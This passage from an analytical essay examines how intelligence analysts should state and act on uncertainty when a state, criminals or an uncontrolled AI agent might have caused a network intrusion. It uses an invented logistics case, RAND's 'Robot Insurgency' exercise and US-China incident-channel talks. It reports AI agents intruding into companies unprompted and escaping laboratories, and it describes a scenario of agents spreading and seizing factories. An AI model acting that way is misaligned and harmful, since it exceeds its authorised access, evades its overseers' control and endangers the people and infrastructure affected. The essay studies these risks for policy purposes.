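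Published statements can also omit qualifications altogether. The headline of a June 2026 ODNI press release refers to "Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID" and gives no probability or confidence rating.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Nobody has publicly confirmed that a novel weapon of the kind proposed in the Havana case has ever harmed anyone, whereas AI agents have broken into real companies without instructions to do so. Analysts who applied the agencies' "very unlikely" judgment about the weapon to an AI case would therefore be using a prior for a mechanism with much less precedent.

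The Havana investigators also had to establish whether an attack had happened at all. Medical research found no consistent set of injuries, and conventional illness and environmental factors could plausibly explain many of the reports. In the logistics case, everyone agrees that the network failed, and the logs show what happened on it.

The two cases also differ in who holds the missing evidence. The agencies thought that a conclusive answer on COVID-19 would most likely need China's cooperation, which China was withholding. An AI company in the investigators' own country might hand over its records in days, or a court might order it to. Low confidence is therefore easier to resolve in an AI case, unless the agent came from a rival state's laboratory or ran on private machines.

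However, a team investigating the failure of a military network might have only a few days to report, whereas the 2021 assessment took 90 days and the health-incident investigation took years. The true rate of AI incidents is also probably still rising.

### How readers understand the words

Most research on probability terms such as "unlikely" has found that readers don't interpret them as the writer intended. Dhami (2018) points out that the errors can accumulate, because agencies build on one another's reports. One analyst might write "unlikely" to mean 42 percent, and an analyst at another agency might read it as 20 percent and use that figure as a prior.

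Official scales don't solve this if readers see only the words. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating Sender-Receiver Agreement in Communicated Probabilities*, gave 1,202 people probabilities as words, as numbers, or as both. Their interpretations agreed with the scale better when they saw numbers, with or without the words, and adding words to the numbers brought no further improvement.

Confidence ratings cause a different problem. A reader told that a judgment has low confidence should consider a wider range of probabilities around the same middle value. *Communicating Uncertainty in National Security Intelligence* (Irwin and Mandel, 2023) reports two experiments in which the confidence rating moved the middle of people's ranges more than it changed their width, as would happen if people read "low confidence" as "improbable". Both intelligence analysts and members of the public confused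 confidence with probability, though only 41 analysts took part.

In an AI case, that misreading could do harm whether the stated probability is high or low. If analysts judge with low confidence that AI was likely responsible, an official might dismiss the finding. If they judge the chance "remote" with low confidence, the official might think AI even less probable, when the low confidence means that the true probability could be much higher.

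In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018) suggest replacing the single confidence rating with separate ratings for how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable people could differ, and how far new information might move the estimate. In their experiment, each of the three affected national security professionals' views of a high-stakes decision differently. In the logistics case, a single rating of "low confidence" would not tell readers that the logs may be quite reliable, that reasonable people could differ enormously about the prior, or that one search of a company's records could change the answer.

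### Do numbers suggest false precision?

The British government states probabilities in words because most intelligence judgments don't rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55 percent could make them look too precise. That worry is reasonable for AI too. The logistics team's 42 percent comes from a chain of estimates that look invented, and an official who sees it might assume it was based on a count.

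Some practitioners dislike even the seven official bands. A former analyst writing in The Cipher Brief calls the scale "restrictive and cumbersome" and says that the best work is often a quick email or phone call. The analyst recalls debates over whether something was likely or very likely, and says the customer only needed to know that it was "likely, and more than probable". In Directive 203, "likely" and "probable" mean the same thing, so that phrase would have confused a customer who knew the directive.

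There is also evidence that rounding probabilities to words loses information. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) rounded 888,328 forecasts about world politics to coarser categories, including ones based on the official terms. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate. However, those forecasters were answering questions that later had clear answers. Attribution teams have very few solved AI cases to learn from, so the result doesn't show that they can tell 42 percent from 46.

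A range such as "between 7 and 59 percent" avoids false precision and shows the reader how unsure the team is. The word "unlikely" leaves the reader unsure what the team meant, and its only advantage is that it is hard to prove wrong. Analysts with no number in mind have a stronger case for using words, but they also have no basis for choosing between "unlikely" and "very unlikely".

### A poor statement and a better one

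A hurried team might report on the logistics network like this:

> We assess with low confidence that a rogue AI agent may have caused the outage. There is no evidence that a foreign government was involved.

"May have" fits a probability of 0.7 percent as well as one of 79 percent. Because the confidence rating is in the same sentence as the likelihood, a reader could take the rating as a sign that AI involvement is improbable. The second sentence leaves out whether anyone looked for signs of a foreign government's involvement, and what signs they would have expected to find. The statement also omits the prior.

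A better version uses the prior of 1 in 100 and explains where it came from:

> An AI agent acting without instructions (42 percent) and a state (46 percent) are about equally probable causes of the outage. Criminals and a malfunction are each about 6 percent probable. Our confidence in these figures is low, mainly because we had to estimate how often AI agents cause such incidents. We assumed 1 in 100. Seven cases became public in 2026, against an estimated 7,000 serious intrusions, and we multiplied that rate by ten to allow for cases nobody recognised. Other analysts could defend anything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50, which would put AI between 7 and 59 percent. Above 1 in 91, AI becomes more probable than a state. The AI companies have not yet searched their logs. If a session matches the intrusion and contains no instruction to attack, the figure for AI would rise to about 97 percent.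 An independent search that found no such session would lower it to about 13 percent. If the same stolen credentials turn up in an attack on a more valuable network, a state will become more probable.

The figures of 97 and 13 percent are based on the assumption that a search would find a matching session in 80 percent of cases in which AI was responsible and 1.6 percent of other cases. Both rates are invented, like the other inputs, and a real team would have to justify them.

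An agency bound by Directive 203 would have to add the official terms, "unlikely" for AI and "roughly even chance" for a state. It should keep the percentages next to them so that nobody mistakes a four-point difference for a clear lead. Many officials will read only the opening paragraph, so the team could warn there that the order of the first two explanations may change once the companies have searched their logs.

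## Choosing a response while the cause is uncertain

An official who reads that a state and an AI agent are about equally likely to have caused an outage still has to choose a response that day. RAND rehearsed this kind of decision with a much worse incident in a scenario called Robot Insurgency, which it ran four times over two months from spring 2025 (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, *Infinite Potential*, 2025).

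### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

Each run lasted two hours. Between 11 and 14 people played the senior officials who advise a US president on national security, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One run had a single official and 11 analysts, while another had only officials.

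In the first turn, participants learned that a cyberattack had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and reports of similar attacks were coming in from around the world. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories. They didn't communicate with anyone, and their motives were unknown.

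Every group spent part of the first turn discussing who was behind the attack, and in particular whether China was. Their preferred response depended on the answer:

| Suspected attacker | Response participants favoured | What it meant for China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move forcefully to prevent further Chinese action, for example in the Taiwan Strait | Confrontation |
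| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | A desired member of the coalition |
| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agent spreading | Urgent, close cooperation |

Participants saw these responses as mutually exclusive. The United States could hardly mobilise its forces against China while asking Chinese network operators for urgent help.

RAND didn't ask participants in the exercise how probable they thought each cause was, so nobody can tell whether a group that wanted to confront China would have done so if it were 55 percent sure China was responsible, or only if it were 95 percent sure. The second turn also told participants that an AI was responsible, so no group had to work that out from evidence, or discover after a military response that it had blamed the wrong country. The designers chose to emphasise loss of control, so the ending isn't evidence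 of how likely a rogue AI is. The runs are better evidence of what experienced people would want to know in such a crisis.

### Steps that help whatever the cause

Participants also looked for "no-regret" responses, which they would choose no matter who was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

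Some of these measures are not quite "no-regret". Isolating a data centre cuts off everyone who depends on it, and participants asked for estimates of the economic side effects of emergency measures. They also doubted that the government could shut down only the riskiest machines, or that it knew which ones those were.

In the invented failure at the defence logistics network, replacing the stolen credentials would lock out a foreign intelligence service, a gang or an AI agent, and would do little harm if the cause turned out to be a malfunction. The team can also prepare to schedule deliveries by hand and ask AI companies to keep their session records. It should copy the logs before anyone rebuilds a server, because rebuilding may remove the evidence along with the intruder.

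### When a small probability is enough

Other precautions make sense only if a particular cause is probable enough. A simple rule gives the threshold. If a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L* should the suspected cause be real, it is worth taking when the probability *p* of that cause satisfies

$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

Suppose the logistics network could disconnect its suppliers' AI agents for a month at a cost of \$2 million, and that this would prevent a further loss of \$100 million if an agent was responsible. The precaution costs 2 percent of that loss, so it is worth taking if the probability that an agent was responsible is above 2 percent. With a prior of 1 in 1,000, the posterior for AI was 6.6 percent, which US intelligence would call "very unlikely". But a 6.6 percent chance of losing \$100 million is an expected loss of \$6.6 million, more than three times the cost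 of the precaution. An official who reads "very unlikely" and does nothing would be making a mistake, even if the analysts' probability is correct.

The rule also shows which disagreements affect the decision. In the logistics case, the posterior for AI passes 2 percent once the prior is above about 1 in 3,500. Analysts whose priors range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50 can therefore agree to disconnect the agents without agreeing on the prior. An analyst with a prior of 1 in 10,000 would get a posterior of 0.7 percent and should oppose disconnecting them.

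*L* has to be the loss that the precaution would prevent. If disconnecting the agents would stop the further damage only one time in four, *L* falls to \$25 million and the threshold rises to 8 percent, so a probability of 6.6 percent no longer justifies disconnecting them. People can also justify almost any precaution by imagining a large enough disaster, so the estimate of the loss needs as much scrutiny as the probability.

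When a step helps against several causes, its value depends on their combined probability. Replacing credentials helps if an intruder has the old ones, whoever the intruder is. With a prior of 1 in 1,000 for AI, the combined probability that a state, criminals or an AI agent is responsible is about 90 percent.

A low confidence rating doesn't change the threshold, but it makes looking for further evidence more worthwhile if that evidence could arrive in time and change the decision.

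### When a high probability is not enough

Retaliating against a state is different, because a mistake costs far more than the price of the operation. Let *B* be the benefit of retaliating if the state was responsible and *H* the harm of retaliating if it wasn't. Retaliation does more good than harm on average only if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, which means

$$p > \frac{H}{B+H}$$

If striking the wrong country would do nine times as much harm as striking the right one would do good, a strike can be expected to do more good than harm only when the probability of having the right country is above 90 percent. If it would do 19 times as much harm, the threshold is 95 percent. The probability that a state caused the logistics failure was 46 percent with a prior of 1 in 100 for AI and 78 percent with a prior of 1 in 10,000, both below these thresholds.

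Those figures are also the probability that some state was responsible, but a government would retaliate against a particular one. If analysts think that, given a state attacker, there is a 60 percent chance it was a particular country, the 78 percent probability becomes 47 percent for that country.

Milder measures require less certainty about who was responsible. If wrongly expelling a few diplomats does about as much harm as rightly expelling them does good, expulsion is justified when the probability that their government was responsible is above 50 percent. Privately asking a government for an explanation is justified at a much lower probability.

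Time pressure can distort these choices. RAND's participants said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses. Fear of another attack is a good reason to spend more on defence, but it isn't evidence that China launched the last one. Striking China would stop the next attack only if China was planning it. A government can usually delay retaliation by a few days with little harm, but a precaution against a spreading agent may be useless after the same delay.

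### Blaming a state wrongly, or excusing one

A government that blames another state for an AI agent's attack leaves the agent running. The government may also lose the help of the country best placed to stop the agent, and the accused country may retaliate because it knows it didn't start the attack.

Wrongly blaming an AI for a state's attack also does harm. The state keeps whatever access it gained and has little reason to stop. Other governments learn that they can disguise their operations as the work of an AI. Cooperation could also help the attacker. If China were responsible, a joint effort to contain the supposed AI agent might involve telling Chinese officials which American networks were vulnerable. RAND's participants also worried that other states would exploit the confusion, and wanted ways to deter them during the crisis.

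For an attack serious enough to start a war, wrongly blaming a nuclear-armed state is probably a worse mistake than wrongly excusing it. A government that excuses a state can still punish it when new evidence appears, but it can't take back a missile strike. This argument is weaker if the records are about to disappear, or if the state is using the delay to prepare a larger attack.

An agent from a foreign laboratory would make the choice harder. After the Hugging Face intrusion, Stella Biderman, who heads the AI research group EleutherAI, told The Washington Post that people would have considered it an act of cyberwarfare if the model had been Chinese. NonZero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem* quotes the remark. If Biderman is right, many Americans might treat an escaped Chinese agent as a Chinese attack, even if nobody in China had ordered one. A government could instead demand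 that China shut the agent down and pay for the damage, without having to prove that Beijing ordered an attack.

### Would leaders wait for the evidence?

Robert Wright, who writes NonZero, used the remark in July 2026 to argue that a mistaken attribution could lead to a world war. In his scenario, a group with no government behind it uses an AI agent to take down part of the US power grid. China hawks blame Beijing on circumstantial evidence, and an unwise president attacks Chinese power grids in return. China retaliates, and the conflict escalates to missile strikes. The first attack in this scenario is a criminal operation with AI as a tool, but an agent that nobody had directed could start the same chain of events.

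Shashank Joshi, The Economist's Washington bureau chief, replied that people were unlikely to wrongly blame China for such an attack. Joshi added that even if they did, the evidence suggests retaliation tends to be limited and doesn't spiral. Someone well known in AI policy, whom Wright doesn't name, replied that if the cause of a blackout was unclear, "we wouldn't jump to a conclusion".

Wright thinks both replies assume a president who appoints capable intelligence officials and listens to them. As a counterexample, Wright cites a Wall Street Journal report in which a senior official said President Trump was in "revenge mode" during 11 straight days of bombing Iran. Wright adds that Americans may overestimate how calmly Xi Jinping would respond, because they overlook the pressure that Chinese nationalism puts on him.

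The RAND runs offer a little support to each side. Participants treated attribution as central, but they also said that fear of further attacks would make them more aggressive. They were advisers in a two-hour exercise, with no voters to answer to and no real deaths. The Hugging Face case is only partly reassuring. Nobody retaliated during the eight days before OpenAI's announcement, but the incident had killed no one and no country was an obvious suspect.

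Wright could be right about what to do even if Joshi is right about the usual outcome. Wright concedes that the scenario is unlikely in the next year or two, but argues that the possibility of nuclear war justifies a serious effort to make it less likely. This argument applies the threshold rule without numbers. Suppose that a mysterious blackout has a 10 percent chance of leading to mistaken retaliation against China, and that such retaliation has a 5 percent chance of leading to war, for an overall risk of 0.5 percent. A measure that halves this risk is worth taking if its drawbacks are less than one four-hundredth as bad as the war.

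### Asking China directly

In all four RAND runs, participants wanted a back channel to China on rogue AI in place before any crisis. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to create something similar. The White House announced a communication channel for incidents and regular talks on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). China's State Council confirmed the agreement in nearly the same words but kept the term "AI" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

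The White House didn't define an incident. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported that before the summit, the US had proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security. On 17 November, EconoTimes (2026) reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* that public statements still didn't cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

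Trump and Xi met again two days later in Shenzhen. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) says Xi called for closer communication on AI safety risks, but it doesn't mention the channel. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Such a rule would keep an AI system from starting a war by itself, but a president could still act without waiting for evidence.

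The channel could still help investigators check an attribution. For example, they might have narrowed an attack on the United States to two equally probable explanations: the Chinese government ordered it, or an agent escaped from a Chinese laboratory. If China would send a prompt alert in 30 percent of escapes, and a false one as a cover story in 3 percent of attacks it had ordered, an alert would raise the probability of an escape from 50 to 91 percent. Silence would raise the probability of a deliberate attack only to 58 percent, because China would usually stay silent in either case.

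If reporting became routine and China sent an alert in 90 percent of escapes, silence would raise the probability of a deliberate attack to 91 percent. Regular use would make the channel far more informative, but it would also give a government that had attacked deliberately a stronger reason to falsely report an escape. The US could check an alert against details it had withheld, just as it could check a developer's confession.

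Before the September agreement, Elmgren and Koh, researchers at the think tank IAPS, proposed a voluntary channel for sharing technical facts in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. They recommended regular non-emergency use. They explicitly excluded attribution, and incidents already attributed to a state would go elsewhere. That restriction is sensible because governments would probably stop sending alerts if each one could lead to an accusation. Each side could still use the facts it received in its own investigation.

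The channel will be useful only if someone answers. Elmgren and Koh note that calls on the existing Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after the US bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after a mid-air collision near Hainan in 2001. A separate telephone link between the two militaries requires 48 hours' notice for a call.
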